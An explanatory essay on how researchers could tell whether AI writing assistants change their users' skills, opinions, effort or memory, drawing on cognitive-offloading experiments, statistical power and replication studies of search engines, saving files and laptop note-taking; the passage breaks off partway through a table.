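# Measuring whether AI writing assistants change how their users think

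## What it means for a writing assistant to change its user

A writing assistant is an AI system that suggests, drafts or revises text while a person writes. These systems range from autocomplete, which suggests the next few words, to chatbots that write a whole essay on request. Researchers can fairly easily compare texts written with and without such a system, but finding out whether it has also changed the writer is harder, partly because "change" can mean several things, some of which never show in the text.

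A hypothetical student writes ten essays for a public policy course, with a chatbot open for all of them. An essay she wrote alone before the course earned 60 marks out of 100. The tenth, which argues firmly for charging cars to enter the city centre, earns 75. The marks are evidence that her essays have improved, but her teacher concludes that she has improved. The chatbot may have supplied the good parts. The student may also have come to support the charge, or got used to putting in less effort. She may write better or worse than before when she has no help. Her general mental abilities, such as working memory (the capacity to hold a few items in mind and work on them), may even have changed, though that is a much larger claim.

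### What would tell the changes apart

The ten marks measure assisted performance, which is how well the student does while the assistant is available. To show that the text has changed, a researcher needs only essays written with and without the chatbot, and graders who do not know which is which. *Writing Is Not Thinking*, Fourie's economic analysis of scholarly writing, treats the quality of the manuscript, which is all that readers see, and the capability of its author as separate products of the same work.

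The researcher has to measure her opinion separately from her essay, since people can argue on paper for views they do not hold, and students often do. This means asking her privately, with no assistant on the screen, how far she supports the charge, both before and after the course. If the essay favours the charge but her rating has not moved, only the text has changed.

Effort is the mental work she does while writing. Researchers estimate it from minutes spent, edits made, her own report or recordings of brain activity. Psychologists call using any action or outside tool to reduce the mental work of a task cognitive offloading. Reducing that work is much of what a chatbot is for, so a drop in effort during the ten essays in October is expected and does not show what she can do in December.

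Measuring whether an assistant has changed its users requires a withdrawal test, in which some people first work with the assistant and then everyone does the same task without it. This measures unaided performance, or how well a person does without the assistant. The test also measures retention if it comes days or weeks later, and transfer if it sets a new kind of task that needs the same skill. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues explain the need for such a test with a thought experiment in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (2024). Learners randomly receive either a high-performing assistant or none, and the assisted learners improve quickly and pull ahead. Then the assistant fails, and Macnamara and colleagues expect the assisted learners to do worse than those who never had it, because the help had hidden the limits on their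 learning. This was a prediction, as they knew of no research at the time on how AI assistants affect a user's skill.

An assistant can have a bad effect on users without affecting their skill. For example, a student who copies a false statistic from a chatbot, even though her own notes contradict it, shows what human-factors researchers call automation bias, a tendency to favour a machine's information even when it is wrong. Macnamara and colleagues point out that this bias ends when the automation is removed, whereas a loss of skill persists.

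A withdrawal test should also measure something more specific than "writing skill". Fourie divides scholarly writing into seven tasks, including putting settled content into grammatical sentences, making a vague idea explicit enough to inspect, criticising a draft, and deciding which claims the evidence supports. A student who states her own argument and then has the chatbot polish the English delegates the sentences but keeps the framing, while a student who asks for an essay and edits it delegates both. The two could get the same result on a grammar test, even though they differ in the more important respect of who did the framing.

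An old objection to this division is that content and expression are inseparable. The economist Deirdre McCloskey holds this view because authors discover the details of an argument, and often its flaws, by writing it out. Fourie accepts much of this and concedes that the objection cannot be fully answered. But researchers can measure whether an assistant changes its user without a theory of how writing and thought are related. They need to be able to observe how an author performs on new problems, without the tool and after a delay.

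To measure general abilities, researchers need tests unrelated to essays, such as repeating a string of digits backwards. If a student writes worse without the assistant but repeats digits as well as before, the damage is to their writing skill rather than a general ability.

### Not learning, losing a skill, and not trying

A poor result on a withdrawal test has at least three explanations, one of which is that the student missed learning she would have done without the chatbot. Suppose she scores 60, the same as before the course, while comparable classmates who wrote their ten essays without the chatbot now score 66. She has lost no ability, but she has missed six marks' worth of learning, which can't be detected from her scores alone. Medical education researchers have debated this problem for longer than writing researchers have, and they have names for it. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking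 AI in clinical decision support*, uses "never-skilling" for the failure to develop a capability. The review *AI-induced deskilling in medicine* uses "upskilling inhibition" for the reduced opportunity to acquire it.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a person already had. A drop in a writer's score from 60 to 54 would be consistent with it, but without the score from before the assistant arrived, a researcher could not tell whether the writer had declined or had never been any better. Deskilling usually happens through disuse, and a person may stop using only part of a skill. Macnamara and colleagues describe a study by Casner and colleagues of airline pilots who had trained to fly by hand and then spent most of their careers with high levels of automation. Their instrument scanning and manual control were rusty but largely intact, while their cognitive skills had declined badly. They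 lost track of the aircraft's position and of the next steps, and failed to recognise faulty instruments. Flying differs from writing, but the result is a reason to test planning and judgment separately from spelling and sentence construction, which may hold up much better.

Greengrass adds a third term, "mis-skilling", for cases in which wrong or biased output becomes part of a person's later reasoning. The student might pick up the chatbot's habit of presenting rough estimates as settled facts, and keep it when she writes alone. Her mark would fall, as it would under deskilling, so a researcher would have to look at the kind of error she made to tell an acquired fault from a lost ability.

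She may also have been able to score 60 but not tried. After a term of quick drafts, she may find an hour of writing unaided tedious. Fourie reports four experiments by Wu and colleagues, with 3,562 participants, in which working with a generative model lowered intrinsic motivation and increased boredom once people returned to unassisted work. Fan and colleagues found no loss of motivation in another experiment, so the question remains open. A researcher can check for low effort by paying for good essays, setting a second essay, or repeating the test a week later. If her score recovers without any retraining, she had the skill all along, but if she has practised in the meantime, she may have relearned it.

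Asking students whether a writing assistant has changed how they think will not settle the question. Macnamara and colleagues argue that people who stop doing a task know they are out of practice, whereas people who continue it with an assistant see themselves succeeding and have little reason to suspect any loss of skill. Learners may also mistake the ease of assisted work for understanding. Both are hypotheses about what people notice, but they are plausible enough that self-reports should not replace a test.

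### Skills and basic cognitive abilities

*Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes skills from basic cognitive abilities. Skills are learned behaviours, supported by relevant knowledge, that people carry out to accomplish a task well. The paper's examples are arithmetic and flying, and essay writing also fits the definition. Basic cognitive abilities are general mental capacities, such as working memory and selective attention, that people draw on when they learn or use any skill. Public worry about AI tends to skip this distinction and move straight from "students write worse alone" to "students think worse".

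They are fairly confident about skills. People acquire and keep skills through practice, so handing all of the practice to an AI "will almost certainly compromise skill acquisition" and may let existing skills decay. They add that much depends on what the person hands over. A student who has the AI submit an answer for her is in a different position from one who asks only for a hint about how to start.

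Cash and colleagues expect basic abilities to be more resilient, mainly because of research on cognitive training. People who practise a memory or attention task get better at it, but the gains do not spread to other tasks as they would if a general capacity had grown. They also cite a review which concluded that when training does change something, people mostly learn to use their existing cognitive resources more efficiently. The amount of those resources seems to stay about the same. If deliberate exercise barely improves working memory, reducing exercise may not weaken it much either.

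This inference is reasonable but has not been demonstrated. An ability that is hard to improve can still decline. Practice does little for a healthy adult's eyesight, for example, but eyesight can still get worse. Training studies add exercise to lives that already contain plenty of mental work, while heavy offloading would remove some of that work, so these studies do not test its effects. Cash and colleagues note an exception. Schooling appears to be associated with modest changes in basic abilities, and they leave open whether offloading over many years, or in early childhood, could have a comparable influence. This exception deserves some weight because essays are part of schooling, but the association does not show which part of schooling is responsible.

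A fall from 60 to 54 in the student's score on an unaided essay would be evidence about her essay writing. Showing that her working memory had suffered would require a separate test of working memory, and probably a study much longer than one term.

### Worse alone, better with the tool

Suppose careful testing rules out boredom and bad luck and shows that the student's unaided level has fallen from 60 to 55. It is still unclear whether she is worse off, because she writes at 75 with the chatbot, which is on her phone, her laptop and every computer at her future workplace.

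In *Partners in Cognition* (1991), Salomon, Perkins and Globerson distinguished effects *with* a technology, which occur while a person works with it, from effects *of* a technology, which remain when the person works without it. Compared with her own earlier marks, the student in this case scores 15 higher with the tool and 5 lower without it. Salomon's *Cognitive Effects With and Of Computer Technology* describes effects *of* a technology as durable and generalizable "cognitive residues". *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* uses the comparison of a pianist who may keep better rhythm while a metronome ticks, but not necessarily afterwards. It connects the two effects with two traditions in education, one aiming at what the individual can carry away and the other at what people achieve while taking part.

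If she writes a share *p* of her work alone, her average change is 15(1 − *p*) − 5*p*, or 15 − 20*p*, which is positive as long as she writes less than three quarters of it alone. This average weights every occasion equally, but some matter more than others. Some of the unaided occasions may be examinations, and others may be cases where the chatbot is wrong and only a competent writer would notice. Macnamara and colleagues accept that people may not need to maintain a skill where an AI is near perfect in nearly all circumstances, but they think the skill keeps its value where new problems keep arising, or where the tool may be biased, offline or mistaken.

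Fourie writes the trade-off as *W* = *Q* + ω*J*, where *Q* is the quality of the present text, *J* is the judgment the author will have next period, and ω is the weight given to that future judgment. An editor assessing a single submission may set ω near zero, but a university teaching first-year students should set it higher. The editor and the university can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the student is worse off.

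One could reply more radically that the score of 55 does not describe her at all. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that an external object can be part of a person's cognitive processes if it is reliably available, easy to access and automatically trusted. Their example is a man named Otto who relies on a notebook. If the chatbot is to her what the notebook is to Otto, testing her without it leaves out part of her cognitive processes. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) object in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that Otto does not check his notebook, whereas users of a language model ought to check its output, so a model that is used well fails the condition of automatic trust. That seems right, but this difference between a chatbot and a notebook does not show that unaided performance is what matters.

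Researchers can measure how well a user performs with a writing assistant and without it, how often she has to work without it, and how many of its errors she catches. Deciding how much independence is worth requires a value judgment, which more data would not settle. A study can report her performance both with and without the assistant, so that readers can weigh independence for themselves.

### Comparing with what would have happened otherwise

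The example so far has assumed that the student's scores are exact and that the chatbot caused any change in them. In practice, her marks might have risen anyway, because of ten rounds of feedback or an easier tenth topic. The causal effect of the assistant is the difference between her result with it and the result she would have had without it over the same term. Nobody can observe that second result for a person who used the assistant, so researchers estimate an average effect across groups.

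The best way to do this is random assignment. Of 128 students, 64 are chosen at random to use the chatbot for the term. The other 64, the control group, write the same ten essays without it and sit the same withdrawal test. If students chose for themselves, users and non-users might differ in motivation or ability from the start. Random assignment tends to spread such differences evenly. It also provides a way to judge the result, which *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) traces to the statistician Ronald Fisher. If the chatbot affected nobody, every student would have earned the same mark in either group. A computer can therefore reshuffle the group labels thousands of times and count how often chance alone produces a gap at least as large as the real one. That proportion is a p-value, and by convention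 researchers call a result statistically significant when it falls below 0.05.

A statistically significant difference can be large or small. Suppose individual scores on the withdrawal test have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical spread around the average) of 10 marks, and the chatbot group averages 5 marks less than the control group. The effect size *d* is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, here 5/10 = 0.5. This lets researchers compare studies that use different marking scales. In the textbook chapter *Effect Sizes*, Lakens gives 0.43 as the median among published psychology studies that were later included in meta-analyses, which pool the results of other studies. When *d* is 0.43, the groups still overlap heavily, and a random person from the higher-scoring group outscores a random person from the lower-scoring group only about 62 per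 cent of the time. The effect on any single student may be larger than average, absent or reversed.

An estimate from 128 students is also uncertain. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, here from about 1.5 to 8.5 marks. If researchers repeated the study many times and the test's assumptions held, about 95% of the intervals they computed would contain the true effect. This does not mean that this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it, although trained people often read it that way. Lytsy and colleagues reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found persistent misreadings of p-values and confidence intervals among students, researchers and statisticians. Lakens, in the chapter *Confidence Intervals*, suggests thinking of the interval's width as the resolution of a picture. The interval in this example excludes zero but is too wide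 to show whether the loss is trivial or serious.

A study can also miss an effect that exists. Statistical power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if there is one. For two equal groups, a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power, Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, offers an approximation short enough to memorise. In terms of the effect size *d*, the number of people needed in each group is

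*n* ≈ 16/*d*²

When scores are measured in standard deviations, the difference between two group averages has a standard error (its typical variation across repetitions of the study) of √(2/*n*). A result is significant if it lies at least about 2 standard errors from zero. For 80% of repetitions to reach significance, the true effect, *d*, must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, because about 80% of a normal curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. So *d* = 2.84 × √(2/*n*), which gives *n* = 2 × 2.84²/*d*², or about 16/*d*².

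An effect of *d* = 0.5 therefore needs 64 people in each group, and *d* = 0.2 needs 400. Halving the effect size quadruples the number of people needed. The formula can also be rearranged to give the smallest effect that a study of a given size has an 80% chance of detecting, which is 4/√*n*, or 0.8 for groups of 25. The approximation slightly overstates the power of very small studies. With 10 people per group, the real power is 76%. The 80% target is a convention that Lakens, in *Sample Size Justification*, says lacks a solid justification. It accepts that one study in five will miss a real effect of the planned size. For 90% power, Lehr replaces the 16 with 21, which raises the two group sizes to 84 and 525.

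If an assistant did lower working memory, the effect would probably be small, and an experiment with 25 people per group would usually miss it. A result of "no significant difference" from such a study is therefore very weak evidence that basic abilities are resilient.

Testing several outcomes also raises the risk of a false positive. If a researcher tests for changes in text, opinion, effort, skill and working memory at the 5% significance level, and the assistant changes none of them, the probability of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, assuming the tests are independent. Preregistration, a dated public record of the hypotheses and analyses made before anyone sees the data, lets readers check whether the headline result is the one the researcher set out to test.

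Even a large preregistered experiment can produce a fluke result, so other teams need to repeat it. A direct replication recruits new students but keeps the methods as close as possible to the original, with the same essay topics, chatbot and withdrawal test. A conceptual replication tests the same claim with different materials or methods, perhaps by having office workers write reports with another assistant. A direct replication that has enough power and finds nothing casts doubt on the original result. A failed conceptual replication is harder to interpret, because the claim may be false or may not extend from students' essays to office reports.

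## Cognitive offloading and memory for saved or searchable information

People offload mental work when they tilt their heads to look at a rotated picture or set a phone to remind them of an appointment. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) reviews research on what leads people to offload and how doing so affects their thinking. Experiments on these effects have mostly measured memory for words, pictures or trivia. They did not test writing, but they provide a developed theory of how using a tool affects people afterwards, and a record of which findings other researchers could repeat.

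### Why people hand work over

Suppose a man has twelve things to buy. He can memorise them, which takes effort and may fail, or write a list, which takes a minute and works as long as he does not lose it. In Risko and Gilbert's account, his choice is metacognitive, meaning that it depends on what he believes about his own memory and about the list. If he doubts his memory, dislikes the effort or trusts the list, he writes it. With the list he buys the right things, but he also has less reason to rehearse them, so if he leaves it at home, he may remember fewer items than if he had never written it. How the trip goes then affects what he believes about his memory and the list next time.

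A person who misjudges his memory or the list may offload too much or too little. *Get the unbalance right* (2026) reviews experiments in which people could set themselves reminders. They usually did better with reminders, but they tended to set more than they needed, and they offloaded more if an earlier stage of the experiment had let them do so. If writing works the same way, a student who has used a chatbot for ten essays may open it for the eleventh out of habit.

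Evidence that effort affects how much people offload is firmer than evidence about confidence. In experiments reviewed in *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021), even a short delay in reaching stored information led people to rely more on their own memory. The findings on confidence conflict. *Intention offloading* reports that people's general and task-specific confidence influences how often they use reminders. But *Individual Differences in Prospective and Retrospective Memory Offloading* (Richmond et al., 2024) found that people who underestimated their memory did not offload more, whether they had to recall information or remember to do something later.

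People also don't seem to have a general tendency to offload. *Individual differences in cognitive offloading* (Meyerhoff, Grinschgl and colleagues, 2021) examined whether people who rely heavily on a tool in one standard memory task also do so in another. Grinschgl and colleagues summarise the result as no correlation. A questionnaire about someone's use of calendars and shopping lists may therefore reveal little about how much of an essay they would leave to a chatbot.

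### Copying pictures from a screen

Grinschgl and colleagues tested the last steps of the account, that offloading improves immediate performance but weakens later memory. Students used a tablet to copy an arrangement of pictures of everyday objects into an empty grid. They could never see the arrangement and the grid at the same time. A student could memorise several pictures at each look, or look often and remember only one or two at a time. Looking often counts as offloading because the screen stores the arrangement for her.

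In the first experiment, 172 students copied 20 arrangements of 12 pictures. A random half had to wait two seconds each time they opened the model. They opened it 2.3 times per arrangement on average, against 3.6 times for students who could look freely. The students who could look freely worked faster, taking 49 seconds per arrangement against 55 for the others, not counting the waiting time, and were no less accurate. After two short tests of working memory, all the students took a surprise test in which they had to rebuild every arrangement from memory. Those who had looked freely put 5.9 of the 12 pictures in the right place, against 7.1 for the others, an effect size of about 0.4.

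The two groups scored almost the same on the working memory tests, but the free lookers remembered these particular pictures less well. A session of about an hour is unlikely to change a basic ability, so the similar scores are weak evidence about long-term use. They do show that it would be misleading to describe the result as "worse memory".

Students who had to wait could also have remembered more because they used the two seconds to rehearse. Grinschgl and colleagues respond with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They found that the number of looks accounted for most of the delay's effect on memory. This helps only a little, because they assigned the delay at random but not the number of looks, and a student with a good visual memory would both look less and remember more. They dealt with this problem better in their third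 experiment by making some students copy one picture per look, which required at least 12 looks per arrangement.

The second and third experiments, each with 172 new students, also varied whether students knew a memory test was coming. The table gives the average number of pictures students in each group later put in the right place. In the first two experiments, "more offloading" means free looking and "less offloading" means looking with a delay. In the third, "more offloading" means forced looking and "less offloading" means free looking.

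| Experiment and type of test | More offloading | Less offloading | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, surprise test (12 pictures) | 5.9 | 7.1 | 1.2 |
| 2, surprise test (8 pictures) | 4.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| 2, announced test (8 pictures) | 5.2 | 6.3 | 1.1 |
| 3, surprise test (12 pictures) | 1.8 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| 3, announced test (12 pictures) | 4.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |

In the second experiment, a warning raised everyone's score by about one picture but did not change the gap. Warned students also looked at the model less often, as if they knew that looking would hurt their memory later. In the third, the warning cut the gap from 2.9 pictures to 1.0, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant, although the forced group still recognised fewer of the right pictures. So the memory gap clearly shrank only for people who had no choice about offloading.

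Grinschgl and colleagues suggest that copying one picture at a time left these students with spare capacity, which they used for memorising once they had a reason to. Extra time may also have helped, since warned students in the forced group spent 45 seconds on each arrangement and unwarned ones spent 35. The second experiment gives only an imprecise estimate of how much a warning changed the gap. It had 43 students in each of four groups, and its standard errors imply an uncertainty of about one picture in either direction, which is as large as the gap itself. A warning might therefore have removed most of the gap without the experiment detecting it.

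All of these tests took place in the same session as the copying, at most an hour later. They show what people had failed to store by then, but they don't measure retention over days.

### Do hard questions make people think of computers?

*Google Effects on Memory*, which Sparrow, Liu and Wegner published in *Science* in 2011, contributed a good deal to public worry about offloading. By October 2020 Google Scholar listed 1,296 citations of it. The paper claims that people who face a hard question start thinking about computers and the internet, and that people remember less of what they expect to be able to find again. These are separate claims, but later discussion has often treated a test of one as a test of both.

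The claim about hard questions came from a colour-naming task, which Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, describes in detail. Students answered a block of easy or hard questions, one of the hard ones being whether Benjamin Franklin gave piano lessons. They then saw words in red or blue and pressed a key to show the colour, while holding a six-digit number in mind. Some words had to do with computers, such as "Google" and "modem", and others did not, such as "Target" and "piano". A word that is already on someone's mind tends to distract them from its colour and slow them down. If *C* and *G* are the average response times to computer words and general words, the claim implies that

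(*C* − *G*) after hard questions − (*C* − *G*) after easy questions > 0

Sparrow and colleagues reported such a difference, with a p-value below 0.03, but Hesselmann found several problems with the result. The main comparison used only four words, Google and Yahoo against Target and Nike, and the paper gives no reason for this choice. If the researchers chose the words after seeing the data, they may have picked out a chance pattern. Each student saw each word only once after each kind of question, so the averages depended on very few key presses. The paper is also unclear about whether 46 or 69 students took part, and its reported degrees of freedom (numbers that follow from the sample size) fit neither.

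Camerer and colleagues repeated the colour-naming experiment in 2018, as part of a project to replicate 21 social science experiments from *Science* and *Nature*. According to the McGill Office for Science and Society's *Digital Amnesia Has Been Exaggerated*, the project obtained similar results for 62% of them, with effects about half as large on average. The colour-naming experiment did not replicate. The team tested 104 people, found no significant effect, and recruited more until they had 234. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, gives p-values of 0.26 for the first round and 0.45 for the pooled data. Both estimates were in the same direction as the original, but neither was statistically significant.

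Sparrow objected to the procedure. Camerer and colleagues showed each word twice per block and asked people to remember one six-digit number through the whole block, whereas the original students saw a new number before every word. She also thought the computer words were out of date, since she had run the experiment in 2006, when Altavista and Lycos were familiar search engines. The objections are reasonable in principle, because distraction might depend on how busy a person's memory is or how fresh the word is. But Camerer and colleagues had asked the original authors for materials and received none, so they had to guess at details missing from the published paper.

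Hesselmann's version addressed many of the objections. People memorised a new number before every word and saw no word twice. The computer words were current, such as "WLAN" and "Spotify", and 31 other people had first rated how strongly each made them think of the internet. The experiment was in German and used some new questions, so it was not an exact copy either. After easy questions, people took an average of 830 milliseconds for general words and 901 for computer words. After hard questions, they took 825 and 821. The formula therefore gives (821 − 825) − (901 − 830), or −75 milliseconds, which is in the opposite direction to the claimed effect but not significantly different from zero.

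To weigh the evidence for no effect, Hesselmann also calculated a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. The data were about five times more likely (a Bayes factor of 5.07) if there was no effect than under an alternative that allowed for effects of various sizes. Someone who started with even odds on the claim should now put them at about five to one against it, and someone who started at five to one in favour should now be undecided.

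That figure comes from 89 of the 117 people tested. Hesselmann departed from the preregistered plan by leaving out everyone over 44, to make the sample more like the original students. With all 117 included, the Bayes factor rises to 9.3, so the exclusion did not create the result. Dropping unusually fast and slow responses in the sample of 89 lowers the Bayes factor to 3.7. Shaw (2022) also failed to find the effect in *No evidence for priming computer terms and question difficulty*. Little evidence still supports the claim that hard questions make people think of computers, although response times in this task vary so much that a small effect could go undetected.

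### Do people forget what they expect to find again?

None of those replications tested whether people forget saved information. Participants answered trivia questions, named colours and memorised only a number. Yet FORRT's atlas, which lists replications by paper, records a single failed replication for the whole of *Google Effects on Memory*. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, also defines the "Google effect" as forgetting what one can look up and cites the 2018 project as evidence against it.

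*Saving-enhanced memory in the real world* (Flusberg and Ramos, 2018) describes the original experiment on memory for saved information, in which people typed 40 trivia statements into a computer. Some believed that the computer would save the statements, and others believed that it would erase them. Those who expected erasure later recalled more, whether or not the researchers had asked them to memorise the statements. The British Psychological Society pointed out that the experiment did not involve the internet, and that notebooks or friends might have produced the same result.

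Other researchers also reported repeatedly failing to find that people remember deleted information better than saved information, according to The Hechinger Report's account of a 2018 meeting of the Association for Psychological Science. In 2021 Schooler and Storm, at the University of California, Santa Cruz, offered a reason. When a practice round showed people that the computer saved files reliably, they later remembered less of what they thought they had saved. When it showed that saving was unreliable, the difference did not appear. A second experiment, using trivia on ten topics, repeated the result for reliable saving.

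This explanation fits Risko and Gilbert's account well, since people who doubt that saved information will remain available have reason to memorise it. Researchers could defend almost any failed finding this way, because they can nearly always name some condition that the unsuccessful studies lacked. But this explanation is more credible because Schooler and Storm varied the condition themselves, and a different laboratory found a large effect after building up trust in a similar way.

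*Study effort and the memory cost of external store availability* (Kelly and Risko, 2022) reports two preregistered online experiments, with 90 and 110 participants. Participants typed lists of 20 words at their own pace and then tried to recall them. They could consult what they had typed when recalling the first three lists, so they learned to expect access. Nobody could consult the fourth list, but only half of the participants knew this in advance. In the first experiment, participants who expected access recalled 24% of the words on the fourth list, compared with 47% for those who knew they would not have it. In the second, the figures were 26% and 43%. The effect sizes were 1.10 and 0.71, well above the typical published effect in psychology.

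The most likely reason is that people who expected to have the list did not try as hard to learn it. In the first experiment, participants who knew they would lose the list spent about 0.8 seconds longer on each word than they had on the previous list. In the second, they spent about 0.5 seconds longer. The others barely changed their pace. Warned participants were also about twice as likely to report using a memory strategy, such as linking words into a story. In the mediation analyses, the change in study time accounted for 21% of the memory deficit in the first experiment and 27% in the second, while strategy use accounted for 45% and 37%. These shares come from separate analyses and may overlap, so they cannot be added together.

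Much of the drop in recall therefore remains unexplained. Kelly and Risko note that their measures of effort were imperfect, and that people who suddenly find their list missing may be too surprised or worried to recall what they know. A test that takes away a writing assistant would face the same difficulty, because a poor essay might reflect the shock of losing the chatbot without notice in the middle of a course. Researchers could reduce this problem by telling everyone that the chatbot will not be available for the test, but only after the practice essays, so that the news can't change how they practise.

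The memory loss is also selective. In earlier experiments that Kelly and Risko review, people with access to a stored list still remembered its general theme and any striking items, but lost more of the exact wording. *The cost of saving* (2025) reports that saving information as photos or screenshots also impairs memory. How people use the tool matters too. In a museum experiment by Henkel, which Flusberg and Ramos describe, visitors who photographed objects remembered less about them unless they had zoomed in on a detail before taking the picture.

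The Hechinger Report describes five experiments from 2021 that involved searching the internet rather than saving files. People who searched for a web page and read it scored lower on a quiz than people who were given the same text or a direct link to the page, yet they were at least as confident as those given the text that they had learned it. In another study, people who attempted a computer programming task before searching for help did better than those who could search straight away. Neither study tested writing, but both suggest that what a person does before consulting a tool can matter as much as whether the tool is available.

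### Saving one thing can help with the next

A person who stops rehearsing one set of facts may have more attention for another. *Saving-Enhanced Memory* (Storm and Stone, 2015) reports this benefit in three experiments. *The Benefits of Saving on New Learning* (Stone and Storm) gives the full procedure for the first. Twenty students studied a list of ten nouns for 20 seconds, then either saved the file or closed it without saving. They studied a second list for 20 seconds, counted backwards by threes for another 20, and tried to recall the second list. They remembered 43% of it when they had saved the first list and 33% when they had not.

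The students knew they could restudy a saved list before its test, so they could safely put it out of mind. If they had kept the first list in mind, it would have competed with the second, an effect psychologists call proactive interference. Two results support this explanation. The Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information* reports that, in a second experiment with 48 students, the benefit disappeared when students had reason to think saving was unreliable. The benefit also disappeared when the first file was too short to interfere much with the next.

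This finding has a better replication record than the colour-naming claim. In Flusberg and Ramos's replication, 50 students either put each paper list in a folder or shredded it. They recalled 3.9 words of the next list after saving and 3.3 after shredding. The effect size was 0.47, compared with 0.72 to 0.93 in the original experiments. These effect sizes use the spread of each person's difference between the two conditions, so they are not directly comparable with effect sizes for separate groups. Larger replications often find smaller effects, and the smaller estimate is probably closer to the truth.

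Runge, Frings and Tempel (2020), in *Specifying the mechanisms behind benefits of saving-enhanced memory*, also found the benefit and extended it from words to movements. In one of their experiments, people remembered less of the verbal material they had saved, so the same act of saving can both help and harm memory. Fellers and Storm (2024), in *The saving enhanced memory effect can be observed when only a subset of items are saved*, showed that saving part of a list can help people remember the rest, whether they save by clicking a button or writing the items out.

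Offloading may also free capacity for another task done at the same time. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2023) gave people the picture-copying task together with an N-back task, which requires judging whether each item in a series matches the one a fixed number of steps earlier. When people could look at the model without delay, those who offloaded more did better on the N-back task. This correlation does not show that offloading caused the better performance. But people also offloaded more when they had the extra task, as one would expect if they were freeing capacity for it.

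### From stored facts to composed arguments

Suppose the student on the public policy course has to explain her tenth essay a week later without looking at it. On this evidence, she will probably remember that she argued for the congestion charge but forget many of the figures. The chatbot may not be the cause, because a classmate who wrote the same essay alone also has a saved copy and just as little reason to memorise it. To measure what the chatbot adds, researchers need to give both students the same access to their essays afterwards and the same expectations about being tested.

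The saving experiments also suggest a possible benefit. If a chatbot formats a student's references and tidies her sentences, she may have more attention left for the argument. In the picture-copying experiments, though, freed capacity seemed to help memory only when people were trying to memorise and had almost nothing else to hold in mind. A student who only wants to finish may use the time for something else, and if the chatbot also writes the argument, she has less of the task left to attend to.

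A chatbot is also a less faithful store than a file, which returns the words that someone put into it. Schooler and Storm's result suggests that users might rely on a chatbot less once they notice it making mistakes, but they may not notice. In *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation*, Risko, Kelly and colleagues (2019) secretly changed lists that people had stored and found that people rarely noticed. People often remembered an inserted item as one they had stored themselves. A student might similarly remember a claim that a chatbot added to her draft as her own, though the experiment did not involve writing essays.

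The findings from the saving experiments are hardest to extend from remembering to composing. People in those experiments had read or typed every item before they offloaded it, so they forgot information they once had. A student who asks for a finished essay may never have worked out the argument, so she has less to forget but has missed more practice. She may also forget every paragraph of an essay she wrote alone and still be better at spotting weak inferences because she wrote it. Or she could memorise a chatbot's argument on one topic and be unable to construct her own on another. Testing her recall of an old essay therefore cannot replace having her write a new one without help.

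Some older experiments come closer to testing a skill. Grinschgl and colleagues cite one in which people who had interacted more with a tool, instead of working in their heads, did worse in a later transfer phase. They also cite research in which calculator users answered more accurately but later recalled the solutions less well. These results make a loss of practice in writing plausible, but they do not show how large it would be, because writing an essay involves choosing what to argue as well as solving a problem set by someone else.

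A direct test would combine the two designs. Researchers could randomly assign students to write with or without a chatbot. All the students would later write a new essay alone, but only a random half of each group would be told this at the start. The unwarned students' essays would show what people learn from ordinary use, and the warned students' essays would show what people can learn with the chatbot when they have a reason to. If using the chatbot lowered scores by about 0.4 standard deviations, the size of the effect in the first picture-copying experiment, Lehr's formula gives 100 students per group to detect the drop. Finding out whether a warning halves the drop would take far more students, because the researchers would be comparing two differences, each with its own error. Each of the four groups would then need about 32 divided by the square of the change in effect size. For a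 change of 0.2, that is 800 per group, or 3,200 students in all.

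## What repeat studies found about laptops, phones, calculators and navigation aids

Laptops, smartphones, calculators and satellite navigation have all prompted worries like the one about search engines, and researchers have had longer to study them than to study chatbots. None of the studies tested an AI writing assistant, and only the laptop experiments involved writing, which was limited to lecture notes. The studies are useful here because some of their conclusions lasted and others did not, and the study's design usually explains why.

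### Typed and handwritten notes

Mueller and Oppenheimer made the best-known claim about laptops in a 2014 paper, *The Pen Is Mightier Than the Keyboard*. They reported that students who type their lecture notes understand the lecture less well than students who write by hand. They argued that this happens because typists tend to transcribe what the speaker says without thinking much about it.

Their first experiment had 67 students at Princeton, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Don't Ditch the Laptop Just Yet*. Each student watched a recorded TED talk and took notes on paper or on a laptop. After about half an hour of unrelated tasks, and without studying their notes, they answered questions about the talk. Students who typed did about as well as those who wrote by hand on factual questions, such as what the three hypotheses about the ancient Indus script are. They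 did worse on conceptual questions, such as why it matters that examples of the script turned up in Mesopotamia. Their notes were longer and contained more of the speaker's phrases.

In the original experiments, students who typed copied more and learned less, and the proposed explanation was that the copying caused the poorer learning. Morehead, Dunlosky and Rawson (2019) tested both findings again with the original talks and questions in *How Much Mightier Is the Pen than the Keyboard for Note-Taking?* Their two experiments had 193 and 222 students. Some students in each experiment wrote on an electronic tablet, and some in the second took no notes. The table gives effect sizes for laptop against paper in the original experiments and the repeats. A copied phrase is any run of three words that appears in both the notes and the talk.

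| Experiment | Typists' lead, words written | Typists' lead, copied phrases | Longhand lead, factual questions | Longhand lead, conceptual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller and Oppenheimer, 1 | 1.43 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| Mueller and Oppenheimer, 2 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Morehead and colleagues, 1 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
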